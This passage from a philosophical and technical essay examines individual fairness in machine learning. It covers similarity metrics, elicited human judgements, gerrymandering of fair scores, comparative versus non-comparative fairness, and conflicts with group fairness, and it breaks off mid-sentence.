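In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) think that people would find it difficult, if not impossible, to judge how similar two individuals are. They instead ask judges only which people are equally deserving, and record the answers as a graph that links each such pair. An algorithm then transforms everyone's data so that linked people have similar new records, while trying to keep people with similar original records close too. Any ordinary model can be trained on the transformed data. Judges need to assess only a small sample of the training cases. Lahoti and colleagues expect these judgements to be subjective and noisy, and combine many people's answers to reduce the noise.

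People from different groups can be hard to compare. Successful researchers in machine learning, for example, tend to have more citations than equally successful researchers in programming languages. In such cases, the judges rank each group separately, and the method links people who hold the same position in their own group, such as the top tenth of each. The judges don't have to compare people across groups, but the method assumes that the two groups are equally deserving overall.

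Bechavod, Jung and Wu, in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, ask for even less. Their algorithm decides about people in batches. After each batch, an auditor names one pair of people whom the algorithm should have treated more similarly, if there is one. The auditor gives no numbers and may change standards between batches. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the share of batches with a violation shrinks toward zero as the number of batches grows. The algorithm's accuracy approaches that of the best rule that would have been fair in every batch.

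The proof assumes that the auditor notices a violation whenever one exceeds a set tolerance, and that the algorithm finds out the correct answer for everyone in the batch. A bank couldn't meet the second assumption, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Since the algorithm learns from its violations, some early applicants have to suffer them.

### Metrics learned from data

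*Fairness Through Awareness* suggested that machine learning could partly automate building a metric. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) offers two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, as the first stage of training a fair model. Both methods still rely on people, who might pick out groups of comparable examples.

A more automatic approach would be to train a second model to find the features that best predict the outcome, and count people as similar if they match on those features. Eva objects that the second model might itself be unfair. In the postcode example, a model trained on past defaults would probably select postcode, and the 20-point gap could then count as fair under the resulting metric.

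Someone therefore has to check the second model. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and perhaps a third model, and so on without end. If some other fairness test is used, it is unclear why that test isn't applied to the first model directly. Not checking the second model means trusting an unexamined model to define fairness. Eva adds that equally accurate models can select different features and so produce very different metrics.

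Dwork and colleagues also suggested considering how people want to be compared with others. Eva replies that a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that is insensitive to racial bias. The model might then pass the fairness test, but it would be strange to call it fair for that reason. Eva prefers to compare groups by how often their members have the predicted outcome, which requires no metric between individuals.

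The regress affects only metrics that a model constructs. It stops if a person decides that postcode is irrelevant, but then the metric is only as good as that person's judgement.

### What people answer

Researchers have mostly studied these judgements in criminal justice. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected people's judgements of predictions about reoffending and used them to compare several algorithms for learning a metric. Two newer experiments give a better idea of how much people agree and which features they consider relevant.

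Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, showed ten annotators pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether a risk tool should treat the two defendants in each pair similarly. The profiles listed age, sex, charge and criminal history. The annotators' agreement was 0.549 on the 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 0.512 on the 500 pairs of white defendants, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are well short of the unanimity that Ilvento's main results require.

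When people disagree about who is similar, meeting every candidate standard can require larger changes to a model's scores than meeting any one of them. Shah shows this with four people whose scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose one standard requires the first two people's scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two, while another requires this only of the middle two. A model can meet either standard without changing any score by more than 1/12. To meet both, it must shrink the range of scores from 1 to 1/2, which means changing some scores by 1/4. With n people, meeting every candidate standard at once can require changes up to n − 1 times as large as those needed to meet the most demanding one alone.

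Shah then asked 60 other people, half of them black and half white, how large a gap between two similar defendants' risk scores was acceptable. Each group judged defendants of its own race. Across 12,000 judgements, black respondents accepted 42 per cent of the gaps and white respondents 50 per cent, but Shah's statistical tests did not establish a difference between the two groups. The median black respondent would accept a gap of 0.039 half the time, and the median white respondent a gap of 0.063.

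Using these tolerances as the standard, Shah compared several models. One trained with a looser tolerance of 0.10 violated the standard for 22 per cent of similar pairs. Training with the respondents' tolerances cut that to 3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 per cent. But Shah also removed every observed violation without changing a single decision, by squeezing all the scores towards 0.5. Scores of 0.90 and 0.40, for example, became 0.54 and 0.49. With a cut-off at 0.5, one defendant still counts as high risk and the other as low risk. (These models used a slightly different set of features from the one the annotators saw, so the comparison tests whether models can meet numerical limits, not whether they match the annotators' views.)

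Nguyen and colleagues tested which features a metric should include. They showed 234 American graduates 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had labelled one low risk and the other high risk. In one pair, both had 15 arrests, but one had one conviction and the other had two. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. If showing a feature had made people more willing to call the different labels fair, that would have been a reason to leave it out of the metric.

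| Information shown | Ratings that called the different labels fair |
|---|---|
| Criminal record only | 54.0% |
| Record and race | 55.9% |
| Record and sex | 54.2% |
| Record and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then read the reasons that some participants had written. Race came up in 13 of them, and in 11 of those the participant called the different labels unfair and dismissed race as irrelevant. Age came up in 66, and in 41 of those the participant used it to justify the different labels, often arguing that a younger person has more time to commit crimes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a metric should include age and sex but ignore race. The ratings alone don't support that distinction, and the researchers also rely on legal arguments, such as that American courts examine distinctions based on age less strictly than those based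 on race or sex.

In more than half the ratings in every condition, participants said it was fair to give opposite labels to two people whom the researchers had selected as highly similar. By the logic of the experiment, each of those ratings counts against the similarity function, but they could also mean that many participants do not accept that similar people must get similar results.

### Bias and conflicting values

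Fleisher objects to relying on arbiters because people have biases they are unaware of, and Ilvento requires only that arbiters have no explicit bias. Asking more people helps only if their errors are random. Suppose every arbiter overstates the distance between black and white applicants by 0.10 and also makes random mistakes. Averaging the answers of 1,000 arbiters would nearly eliminate the random mistakes but leave the 0.10 overstatement. A model could then give equally qualified black and white applicants chances that differ by 10 percentage points and still satisfy individual fairness under the resulting metric. Fleisher recommends also checking group statistics, which can reveal a bias in the metric.

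Even an unbiased arbiter needs to know which comparisons are fair. Fleisher imagines two universities whose admissions models both use race. The first model learned from past decisions that favoured white applicants. Its predictions of who will succeed are accurate, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second university gives black applicants extra points because the admissions test may be biased against them and they tend to have less access to preparation. Its metric treats a white applicant with 1400 points as similar to a black applicant with 1250.

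With a suitable metric, either model can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Fleisher considers the first clearly worse, but this rests on a moral judgement about when it is fair to use race, which someone has to make before building the metric. Individual fairness is therefore circular as a definition of fairness. It might still be useful, since a metric could combine many moral judgements and the condition could be used to test whether a model is consistent with all of them. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but only for tasks where one metric can represent all the values involved.

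Some values may have no common scale. In another of Fleisher's examples, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. If being undecided means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, then Bridget is as far away as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is now, so Claire's distance has not changed. But Claire's application has improved, so her distance must have shrunk, and no set of numbers can satisfy both requirements.

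The argument is weakest where it treats the committee's indecision as a judgment that the candidates are equally far from the ideal. A defender could put the improved Claire slightly closer to the ideal and say that the indecision reflects a conflict of values, which a metric doesn't have to record. The Lipschitz condition could still be applied to those distances, but they would represent a compromise that the committee never made. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, which would avoid false precision but place weaker limits on how a model can treat people.

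### Passing the test on purpose

A good metric does not rule out manipulation. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that someone can alter a model's scores to harm one group while still satisfying the Lipschitz condition. One method is to flatten part of the scale. In the example below, everyone who scores between 0.40 and 0.50 drops to 0.40, and everyone above that range loses 0.10.

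| Score before | Score after | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.86 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 0.40 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 | 6 |

No two people's scores are further apart than before, so the new scores satisfy individual fairness if the old ones did. Both groups averaged 0.468 before the change. Group A's average fell further, to 0.400 compared with 0.432 for group B, because more of group A was in the flattened range.

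The other method reverses part of the scale. A manipulator could flip the scores between 0.50 and 0.60 around 0.50, so that 0.60 becomes 0.40, and subtract 0.20 from every higher score. The person who had 0.60 then ranks below the person who had 0.50. If the targeted group has many members in that range, this puts its weaker candidates ahead of its stronger ones. The result is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues had wanted to prevent. Both methods work only if the groups have different distributions of scores, and comparing the groups' average scores would expose the flattening in the table.

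Räz also shows how little the condition requires under some metrics. Suppose the data identify each person uniquely, as a fingerprint or a full address might, and the metric puts any two different records 1 apart. Two people's chances can never differ by more than 1, so every possible model passes. Another mathematically acceptable metric puts everyone 0 apart, and then only a model that treats everyone identically passes.

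Leaving pairs out of the comparison has much the same effect as placing them far apart. Shah notes that a rule comparing defendants only within their own community would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in another.

### Putting the choice in public

Defenders can reply that the need for a metric is an advantage. Every lender already decides whether postcode should matter, usually inside a model that nobody outside the firm can see. Having to specify a metric forces the lender to state that decision, so applicants and regulators can dispute it. Räz agrees that making such choices explicit has merit, but asks why they should be expressed as distances. A lender could be just as open about other requirements, such as never ranking a stronger applicant below a weaker one.

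The reply also depends on how the lender obtained the metric. Anyone can dispute a published rule that ignores postcode, but far fewer people could dispute a table of 210 separate weights, such as the Mahalanobis metric for 20 features in Olson and colleagues' synthetic tests. Bechavod and colleagues' method produces no metric, so the public could examine only the auditor's list of complaints.

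## Can a fairness test judge one person without comparing them with others?

Even a metric that everyone accepted would leave a problem, because the Lipschitz condition uses the metric only to limit the gaps between people. The comparison objection starts from that fact and concludes that individual fairness is not individual:

1. A test is individual only if its verdict on one person's treatment does not depend on how the model treats anyone else.
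2. Under the Lipschitz condition, the verdict on one person's treatment does depend on how the model treats others.
3. The Lipschitz condition is therefore not an individual test.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a small example can prove premise 2. Defenders dispute premise 1, which assumes that a decision can be fair or unfair to someone even when there is nobody to compare them with.

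### Two drivers with the same expected claims

Maya and Tom drive different cars and live in different towns, but each has expected claims of £400. Their insurer measures the distance between two drivers as the difference in their expected claims, and nobody disputes this metric. The distance between Maya and Tom is 0, so the Lipschitz condition requires the insurer to charge them the same pure premium.

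| Maya's price | Tom's price | Lipschitz condition | Who pays more than their expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | £400 | Satisfied | Nobody |
| £400 | £900 | Violated | Tom |
| £900 | £900 | Satisfied | Maya and Tom |

Suppose an insurer charges Maya £400 and Tom £900, and an auditor reports that this violates individual fairness, which requires similar people to be treated similarly. The insurer could cut Tom's price to £400, but it could also satisfy the condition by raising Maya's to £900. Maya would then pay the insurer £500 more, and the violation would disappear even though Tom's price and expected claims hadn't changed. Whether Tom's price violates the condition therefore depends on what Maya is charged.

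The condition limits how much prices differ but not how high they are. If an insurer adds £500 to every customer's price, the gaps stay the same, so prices that passed before will still pass. The condition does rule out some other markups. If the insurer charged everyone 2.25 times their expected claims, a driver with expected claims of £600 would pay £1,350. That is £450 more than Tom would pay, although their expected claims differ by only £200.

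Levelling down means making people equal by worsening the position of those who are better off. Ben-David and colleagues, who defend comparative tests, describe a case in which it is also the cheapest fix. Suppose a firm's model accepts one of 100 similar applicants and rejects the other 99, each of whom can complain and potentially sue. The firm can remove all 99 complaints by rejecting the one successful applicant. Ben-David and colleagues note that the original decisions were better for that applicant and worse for nobody.

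Simons (2016), in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice*, uses criminal sentences to explain why only some complaints can be resolved by changing either person's treatment. In one example, a judge who may impose any sentence from five to ten years gives one offender five years and an equally guilty offender ten. The judge can correct this by giving both the same sentence within that range. But if the law entitles an offender to a five-year sentence and the judge imposes seven, the only remedy is to reduce it to five.

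Tom has both kinds of complaint. He pays more than Maya, which any shared price would fix. He also pays £500 more than his expected claims, which only a lower price for him would fix. The Lipschitz condition detects only the first complaint.

Lawmakers can restrict how a violation is corrected. Simons points out that the American Equal Pay Act forbids employers from correcting unequal pay by cutting someone's wages. An insurance regulator could likewise forbid insurers from correcting a violation by raising a price, and Tom would then get his £400. But the ban would not apply to an insurer that had charged both drivers £900 from the start, because there would be no violation to correct.

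### When everyone gets the same bad treatment

Fleisher gives two counterexamples to the claim that similar treatment is enough for fairness. In one, a system that advises a university recommends rejecting every applicant. In the other, the designers of a tool that predicts reoffending give similar defendants similar risk scores, then raise every score by the same large amount for no reason. Both systems treat similar people similarly, but Fleisher argues that the capable applicants and the defendants can still complain of unfairness. Anyone can produce more examples by taking a model that passes the test and making everyone's results arbitrarily worse by the same amount, as the insurer does when it charges both drivers £900.

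It matters that the change is arbitrary, because people often accept a burden that falls on everyone. Airports scan every passenger's bag, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people regard this as fair, and might object if the airport searched only high-risk passengers. Passengers can accept the purpose of the scans, whereas the designers had no reason to raise the scores. The Lipschitz condition can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't include the reasons for a decision.

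Rejecting everyone also satisfies many of the other definitions. No weaker applicant gets a better chance than a stronger one, as meritocratic fairness requires. Nobody would have done better as a member of another group, so the system is counterfactually fair. It satisfies statistical parity and equal error rates too, because it rejects all applicants, good and bad, in every group. The inequality index is an exception. Refusing all ten loan applicants scored poorly on it, because its calculation begins with what each applicant deserves.

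A defender could reply that the rejected applicants suffer an injustice or some other wrong, but not unfairness. Fleisher has several answers. On John Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness, so the two may be impossible to separate. Many philosophers also hold that treatment is fair only if the person has no reasonable grounds to reject it, and the applicants clearly have such grounds. Fleisher adds that if one of them said "that's unfair", nobody would be tempted to correct them. Finally, if fairness allows a university to reject everyone for no reason, a fairness test is less useful for making machine learning ethical.

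The last answer is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on how people use the word "fair". But it shows only that a firm needs to meet requirements besides similar treatment. Fleisher accepts that similar treatment may be one of several requirements of fairness, and that a clear violation of it is evidence that something is wrong.

### Does "treat likes alike" add anything?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argues in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating likes alike has no content of its own and that lawyers and philosophers should stop using it.

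The argument begins with the word "likes", which must refer to people who are alike in a way that matters morally. No two people are alike in every respect, so the principle would never apply if likes had to match completely, and everyone would have to get the same treatment if one shared feature were enough, because any two people share something. Knowing what matters requires a rule about who should receive what. But anyone who has that rule can apply it to each person, and people who are alike under the rule will automatically get the same treatment.

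In the insurance example, Maya and Tom are alike because they have the same expected claims. These matter because of a rule that each customer's price should equal their expected claims. That rule already sets both prices at £400, so also requiring the prices to be equal would add nothing. But requiring only equal prices would allow the insurer to charge them £900 each.

Westen accepts that some rights involve other people. Shareholders with equal stakes have equal votes, for instance, but on his view this equality just follows from the rule that votes are proportional to ownership. The law professors Chemerinsky and D'Amato objected that equality has moral content of its own. In *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, Westen (1983) replied that equality is empty by definition, even in the phrase "all men are created equal".

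Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, objects that by Westen's standard, rules are empty too. The American constitution protects "the freedom of speech". Suppose one state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and another makes it a crime to hang anyone, including the governor. The constitution's wording doesn't settle whether hanging an effigy is speech. A court has to decide whether it is more like a public speech criticising the governor or hanging one's spouse. Lawyers therefore need comparisons to work out what a rule requires. Burton concludes that if we discard equality, we must discard rules too, which would make legal argument impossible.

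Burton shows that comparing cases is often the only way to find out what someone is due. Insurers, for example, estimate Tom's expected claims from records of how often other drivers crashed. But the price Maya pays doesn't help them estimate his claims, so Burton's point doesn't make Tom's proper price depend on hers.

Westen's argument is weaker when no rule determines a single right outcome. The judge in Simons's example could lawfully have given either offender anything from five to ten years, so neither sentence was wrong by itself. The offender who got ten years can object only by pointing to the one who got five. Prices can raise the same problem once the insurer adds its profit. Suppose any profit between £20 and £80 would be reasonable on either driver's policy. If the insurer adds £20 to Maya's price and £80 to Tom's, each price is acceptable by itself, and Tom's only complaint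 is that Maya pays less. Westen could say that a further rule applies, such as "the same profit from the same risk". But nobody could apply that rule to Tom without knowing what Maya pays, so the comparison is no longer redundant.

### Unfair or just mistaken?

Ben-David and colleagues reject premise 1 of the comparison objection because they think fairness always involves a comparison. In their example, an applicant's preferred university turns them down, and they go on to graduate with distinction from a similar one. This suggests that the first university made a mistake, but it may not show that the university was unfair. Ben-David and colleagues think the applicant would have a stronger case for unfairness if a friend from the same school had got in with lower grades and test scores.

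They turn this into a postulate that every fairness notion must be based on comparisons. A notion N takes a decision rule f and a population P, and returns 0 for "fair" or 1 for "unfair". It must meet two conditions:

- If everyone in the population has exactly the same features, N returns 0, whatever the rule decides.
- If two rules make the same decisions about everyone in the population, N gives them the same verdict.

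So if Tom were the insurer's only customer, £900 and £9,000 would both be fair prices. Ben-David and colleagues accept that a decision about one person can be wrong, but treat this as a question of accuracy or non-comparative justice.

This postulate applies to group fairness as well, so they add another condition, finite evidence, to make a notion individual. A notion has the k-finite evidence property if, for every unfair rule, some set K of at most k people from the population is enough to show that the rule is unfair. For K to count as evidence, N must still return 1 for any other population that includes K, and for any other rule that makes the same decisions about the people in K.

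On this account, a notion of fairness is individual if particular people can prove a violation by pointing to their own cases. For the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough (k = 2). If Maya pays £400 and Tom pays £900 in violation of the condition, their two cases still prove it however many customers the insurer adds and whatever it charges them. People can't prove a violation of statistical parity this way, because decisions about others can remove it. Suppose a bank approves one of two applicants from group A and neither of two from group B. If it then approves two more applicants from group B, both groups have an approval rate of 50 per cent and the violation disappears, but the two people it turned down from group B are no better off.

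A second postulate requires that, for every set of evidence, a meaningful individual notion identify who was mistreated. At least one person in the set must not have been mistreated, because someone can be worse off only if somebody else is better off. Ben-David and colleagues justify the postulate by pointing out that a plaintiff has to show that they were personally harmed. The Lipschitz condition fails this postulate because it establishes only that Maya's and Tom's prices are too far apart. The meritocratic definition and the convexity requirement both pass. A simple way to repair the Lipschitz condition is to rank the possible decisions. If lower prices count as better, Tom is the one who was mistreated.

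Identifying the victim also lets an auditor look for discrimination against groups. Suppose Maya belongs to group A and Tom to group B. If the test reports only that the pair violates the condition, each group has one member in the violation, and the auditor can't tell which group is being mistreated. If the test identifies Tom as the victim, the auditor can compare how often members of each group are mistreated and still identify the individuals affected.

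But the person the ranking identifies may not have been overcharged. If Maya pays £400 and Tom pays £100, the ranking identifies Maya as the victim, although her price equals her expected claims. She may have a comparative complaint, since Tom got a discount that she didn't. If both drivers pay £900, there is no violation and so no victim, although Maya now pays £500 more than her expected claims. The ranking therefore shows which of two people did worse, not whether either got less than they were due.

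Someone who has been mistreated may also struggle to find the evidence. One measure that Ben-David and colleagues propose is the probability that a random sample of other people contains enough evidence to prove that a particular person was mistreated. Among the 100 similar applicants, a rejected applicant who compares results with one other, chosen at random, has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the successful one. Comparing results with 50 random applicants raises the chance to about 50 per cent. An auditor with all the records would find the evidence at once, but an applicant or customer rarely sees anyone else's result.

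The admissions example is also weaker support for the first postulate than it seems. The friend's success might matter because it shows that the university had places and considered lower grades good enough, so it had no good reason to turn the applicant down. If the university had published a rule admitting everyone above a certain grade, the applicant could prove this without mentioning the friend. The comparison may therefore be evidence of the wrong without being part of it. Fleisher's example of the university that rejects everyone supports this reading, because many people would call those rejections unfair even though nobody got in.

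### A parallel dispute about discrimination

Legal scholars disagree about whether discrimination requires a comparison. Hellman (2016), in *Two Concepts of Discrimination*, finds both a comparative and a non-comparative conception in American law. Under the comparative conception, a policy discriminates if it fails to treat people as equals, while under the non-comparative one, it discriminates if it fails to treat each person as they are entitled to be treated. An applicant might make a non-comparative claim, for example, that a university must not consider their race, however it treats other applicants.

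Simons doubts that this claim is non-comparative. A typical complaint comes from a white applicant whom a university rejected while admitting a minority applicant with the same qualifications. Simons argues that the white applicant would have nothing to complain about without that disadvantage. To test this, he imagines a tax office that makes black people file two weeks before white people one year and reverses the order the next, so that neither group loses out over time. He agrees that the policy is troubling, but thinks this is at least partly because of the country's history of racial inequality.

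Simons thinks that even the demand to be treated as an individual is comparative. He interprets it as a demand to be treated differently from others in the same category, in proportion to one's own characteristics. Hellman replies in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination* that the core of this critique rests on a confusion.

Simons may be right about race but wrong about other complaints. He tests a complaint by removing the disadvantage and seeing whether the complaint remains. If Maya's price rises to £900, Tom no longer pays more than an equally safe driver. But he still pays more than twice his expected claims, and he can object to that.

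### Comparing a person with their hypothetical self

Counterfactual fairness seems to avoid comparing people with one another, because it requires that a person would have got the same result if their group had been different. Suppose an insurer charges 5p a mile and Omar drives 10,000 miles a year, so he pays £500. In the insurer's causal model, being a man adds 2,000 miles a year to how far someone drives. As a woman, Omar would have driven 8,000 miles and paid £400, so the price is counterfactually unfair. The insurer can work this out without knowing what any other customer pays.

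Ben-David and colleagues cite counterfactual fairness but don't classify it. Counterfactual fairness conflicts with their first postulate, because Omar's price could fail the test even if he were the only customer. The result also depends on what the insurer would charge for a record that may not belong to anybody. If it is unfair to charge a sole customer more because he is a man, then either the postulate is wrong or the comparison can be with someone who doesn't exist.

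Some work supports including hypothetical people in the comparison. One of Ben-David and colleagues' measures counts a person as mistreated if any possible person could serve as evidence of it, although they warn that this may be too cautious. Simons likewise defines comparative injustice as depending on how others were or would have been treated. By that definition, Omar's complaint could still be comparative, because it concerns what the insurer would have charged a woman in his position.

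Other customers also affect the test through the causal model. Nobody can observe Omar as a woman, so the insurer has to estimate the 2,000 miles from other drivers' records. If those records had shown no effect of sex on mileage, the insurer would have concluded that Omar would drive 10,000 miles either way, and his price would have passed, even though neither his actual mileage nor his price had changed.

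This doesn't make the test comparative in the sense of premise 2, because the insurer uses data on how far other people drive, not on how it treats them. A doctor who estimates what would have happened to a patient without a drug also relies on other patients' records, but the question is still about this patient. Relying on other people's data matters more for the generalisation objection.

Some philosophers doubt that the hypothetical self makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a hiring model that favours people who studied mathematics. If being male in a society partly means being steered towards mathematics, then one can't change a person's sex and leave everything else about them the same. Weinberger replies that researchers can instead use a causal model to study the signals of race or sex, such as a name on an application.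 The dispute is unresolved, and it affects how much a test like Omar's can reveal.

Even if the idea of a hypothetical self makes sense, the test would not help Tom. An insurer is counterfactually fair if it would charge him £900 whatever his sex or race, even though his expected claims are £400. A test can therefore avoid the objection that it compares him with other people and still fail to measure whether he gets what he is due.

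### What the objection proves

If fairness is comparative by nature, premise 1 requires something no fairness test could provide. The objection then shows only that "individual" must mean something else, and finite evidence is a reasonable candidate for that meaning. A comparative test also limits what a firm can claim after passing it. An insurer that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can tell Tom that no driver with the same expected claims pays less than he does, but not that £900 is the right price.

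If people can also be treated unfairly without any comparison with others, the Lipschitz condition leaves out part of fairness, including Tom's complaint that he pays more than his expected claims. American constitutional law allows both kinds of complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equal protection clause mostly covers whether a person is treated as well as others, while the due process clause covers whether they are treated as they should be. An insurer would similarly need to compare drivers' prices with one another and each price with that driver's expected claims.

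If all drivers pay exactly their expected claims, the gaps between their prices equal the distances between them, so the Lipschitz condition holds too. When some prices are wrong, the two checks can rank models differently. A model that charges Maya £400 and Tom £900 overcharges one driver and violates the Lipschitz condition. An insurer that used only that condition would instead choose a model that charges both £900, which satisfies it but overcharges both drivers. But checking each price separately is also difficult, because the insurer cannot look up Tom's expected claims and has to estimate them from drivers it considers similar to him.

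## Is individual fairness a kind of group fairness?

When an insurer estimates Tom's expected claims from the records of drivers with the same age, car and town, it judges him by features he shares with them. The generalisation objection starts from this fact, and Binns concludes from it that individual fairness is a special case of group fairness. Eva also challenges the distinction, by rewriting the Lipschitz condition for groups and arguing that group criteria detect bias at least as well as the original.

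### Individualised justice

Binns compares individual fairness with individualised justice, a seemingly similar idea from legal philosophy. Individualised justice requires a decision-maker to assess people on their own qualities and circumstances rather than by rules drawn from earlier, similar cases. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer traces it to Aristotle's remark that some matters cannot be settled rightly in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, "justice in the particular case". Individualised justice is also one reason to have an official review an algorithm's decisions, since the official can consider mitigating circumstances that the algorithm does not.

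Suppose two loan applicants have the same income and have each missed two payments, one because of a hospital stay and the other because they forgot. A model that uses only income and the number of missed payments gives both the same score, based on what earlier borrowers with two missed payments did. Equal scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but individualised justice requires someone to ask why the payments were missed. Recording hospital stays would not solve the problem, because the model would then score the first applicant based on what other borrowers who had been in hospital did.

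Binns concludes that individual fairness is a kind of generalisation about groups, where each group consists of the people at one point in the metric's space. He adds that if the real aim is respect for individuals, it may be better not to use machine learning for the decision.

This argument is convincing about models, but it cannot show that a particular fairness test is a group test, because all models that learn from past cases generalise, whichever test they pass. The Lipschitz condition would be a group test only if it did no more than compare groups, and it does more. Suppose ten applicants have a credit score of 0.50 and ten have 0.55, and the metric is the difference in scores. The bank gives everyone in the second ten a 0.45 chance of a loan. In the first ten, it picks five people by surname and gives them a 0.80 chance, and gives the other five no chance. The average chances are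 0.40 and 0.45, which is an acceptable gap for groups whose scores are 0.05 apart. The Lipschitz condition still fails, because people with identical scores have chances of 0.80 and 0.

In this dispute, "group" can mean people who share features or people whose treatment is judged by its average. Individual fairness relies on groups in the first sense, but under it a good average for the group does not make up for bad treatment of a member.

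Räz replies to Binns that individual fairness is compatible with individualised justice when the data identify each person uniquely and the metric sets the distance between any two people to 1, so that nobody is grouped with anyone else. But every model then satisfies individual fairness, so the condition permits individualised justice without requiring it. A unique identifier, such as a fingerprint, also doesn't help the model, because the model can't learn what a feature predicts if only one person has it.

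The difficulty also arises with less extreme data. Räz considers a test that requires the same prediction for any two people with the same probability of an outcome such as defaulting on a loan. As the data become more detailed, fewer people have exactly the same probability, so the test places fewer constraints on predictions.

### Where the conflicts come from

Binns also argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. When they seem to conflict, the cause is usually an unstated assumption about why the groups differ. In his example, a college finds that applicants from one group have lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. If the college believes adversity lowers their scores by 100 points on average, it can require parity between the groups, or use a metric that treats a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from the other. If it believes the gap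 reflects free choices, it can leave the scores as they are and use a group criterion that allows the gap, such as calibration.

| Assumed source of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on unadjusted scores | Calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

On this account, the familiar conflict between individual and group fairness arises because the unadjusted metric and statistical parity rest on opposite assumptions. The adjusted metric and calibration conflict for the same reason, but in that case the individual measure is the one that corrects for injustice. Two group measures can also conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute.

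A theorem makes it possible to test this claim. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study corrections that achieve statistical parity while changing a model's scores as little as possible, measured by squared error. They prove that, under mild assumptions, such a correction always violates the Lipschitz condition unless the scores satisfied parity to begin with. (Giving everyone the same score would satisfy both, but it would make the model useless.)

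For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and scores are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.70 in group A and from 0.40 to 0.60 in group B. The smallest correction lowers every score in A by 0.05 and raises every score in B by 0.05. An applicant from A and an applicant from B who both had 0.55 now have 0.50 and 0.60. The distance between them was 0, so no constant L would allow this gap.

The threshold form of individual fairness is easier to satisfy. Suppose it requires people whose original scores were within 0.05 of each other to have final scores within 0.15. The full correction passes, because it adds at most 0.10 to any gap. If the limit were 0.10, the bank could make half the correction and leave the groups' averages 0.05 apart. Xu and Strohmer prove more generally that at least part of the correction toward full parity is possible when the threshold for final scores is larger than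 the threshold for original scores.

If Binns is right, the remaining conflict comes from the choice of metric. If injustice lowers every score in group B by 0.10, then a 0.45 from B represents the same creditworthiness as a 0.55 from A. The correction turns both into 0.50. Under a metric that includes this adjustment, the corrected scores satisfy both the Lipschitz condition and parity. Dwork and colleagues had similarly suggested looking for the metric closest to the original under which the two groups are no longer far apart.

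But the agreement depends on injustice explaining the whole gap. If it explains only half, a 0.50 from B is equivalent to a 0.55 from A, but full parity turns them into 0.55 and 0.50. Equivalent people then get different scores, so the conflict returns, although everyone's assumptions are now explicit. The adjustment is also a generalisation, since it adds the same amount to the score of everyone in group B, including people who faced no obstacles. Binns accepts that a man could still complain of losing a loan to a "less qualified" woman under an adjusted metric, but replies that the man must then dispute the assumption behind the adjustment.

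The first row of the table has a different weakness. Calibration and an unadjusted metric may both suit someone who thinks the gap is benign, but they don't protect the same people. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that is perfectly calibrated although it gives everyone in a group the same score. If half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay, a bank could do this by scoring everyone in A at 0.50 and everyone in B at 0.20. Two applicants with identical finances but from different groups would then have scores 0.30 apart, which the unadjusted metric forbids.

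Recent work is divided in the same way. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) follows Binns and removes the conflict by adopting the view that groups should be treated equally and changing the data to match before training. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) calls individual and group fairness complementary and measures each separately on the same loan decisions. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) relies on Dwork and colleagues' result that the conflict depends on how far apart the groups are.

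Benítez-Peña and colleagues go further, writing that the two families are incompatible "except in trivial cases". The theorem they cite covers only the strict Lipschitz condition and the most accurate corrections. Most of the methods in their survey train a model with one penalty for group disparities and another for inconsistent treatment of similar people, and the user sets the weight of each. They find little guidance on choosing those weights, and most of the tests use the same three datasets. If Binns is right, the choice depends on why the groups differ, which trying different weights cannot reveal.

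### Base rate tracking

Eva's argument begins with a version of the Lipschitz condition for groups. For any two protected groups X and X′:

D(X, X′) ≤ d(X, X′)

Here d measures how different the groups are and D measures how differently the model scores them. A natural choice for d is the difference between the groups' base rates, the share of each group that has the trait the model predicts. For D, Eva uses the difference between the groups' average scores. The condition then requires the difference in average scores to be no larger than the difference in base rates.

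This is half of a criterion that Eva calls base rate tracking. The other half requires the gap in average scores to be no smaller than the gap in base rates, so that a model also can't treat different groups as if they were alike. Stewart and colleagues write the whole criterion as

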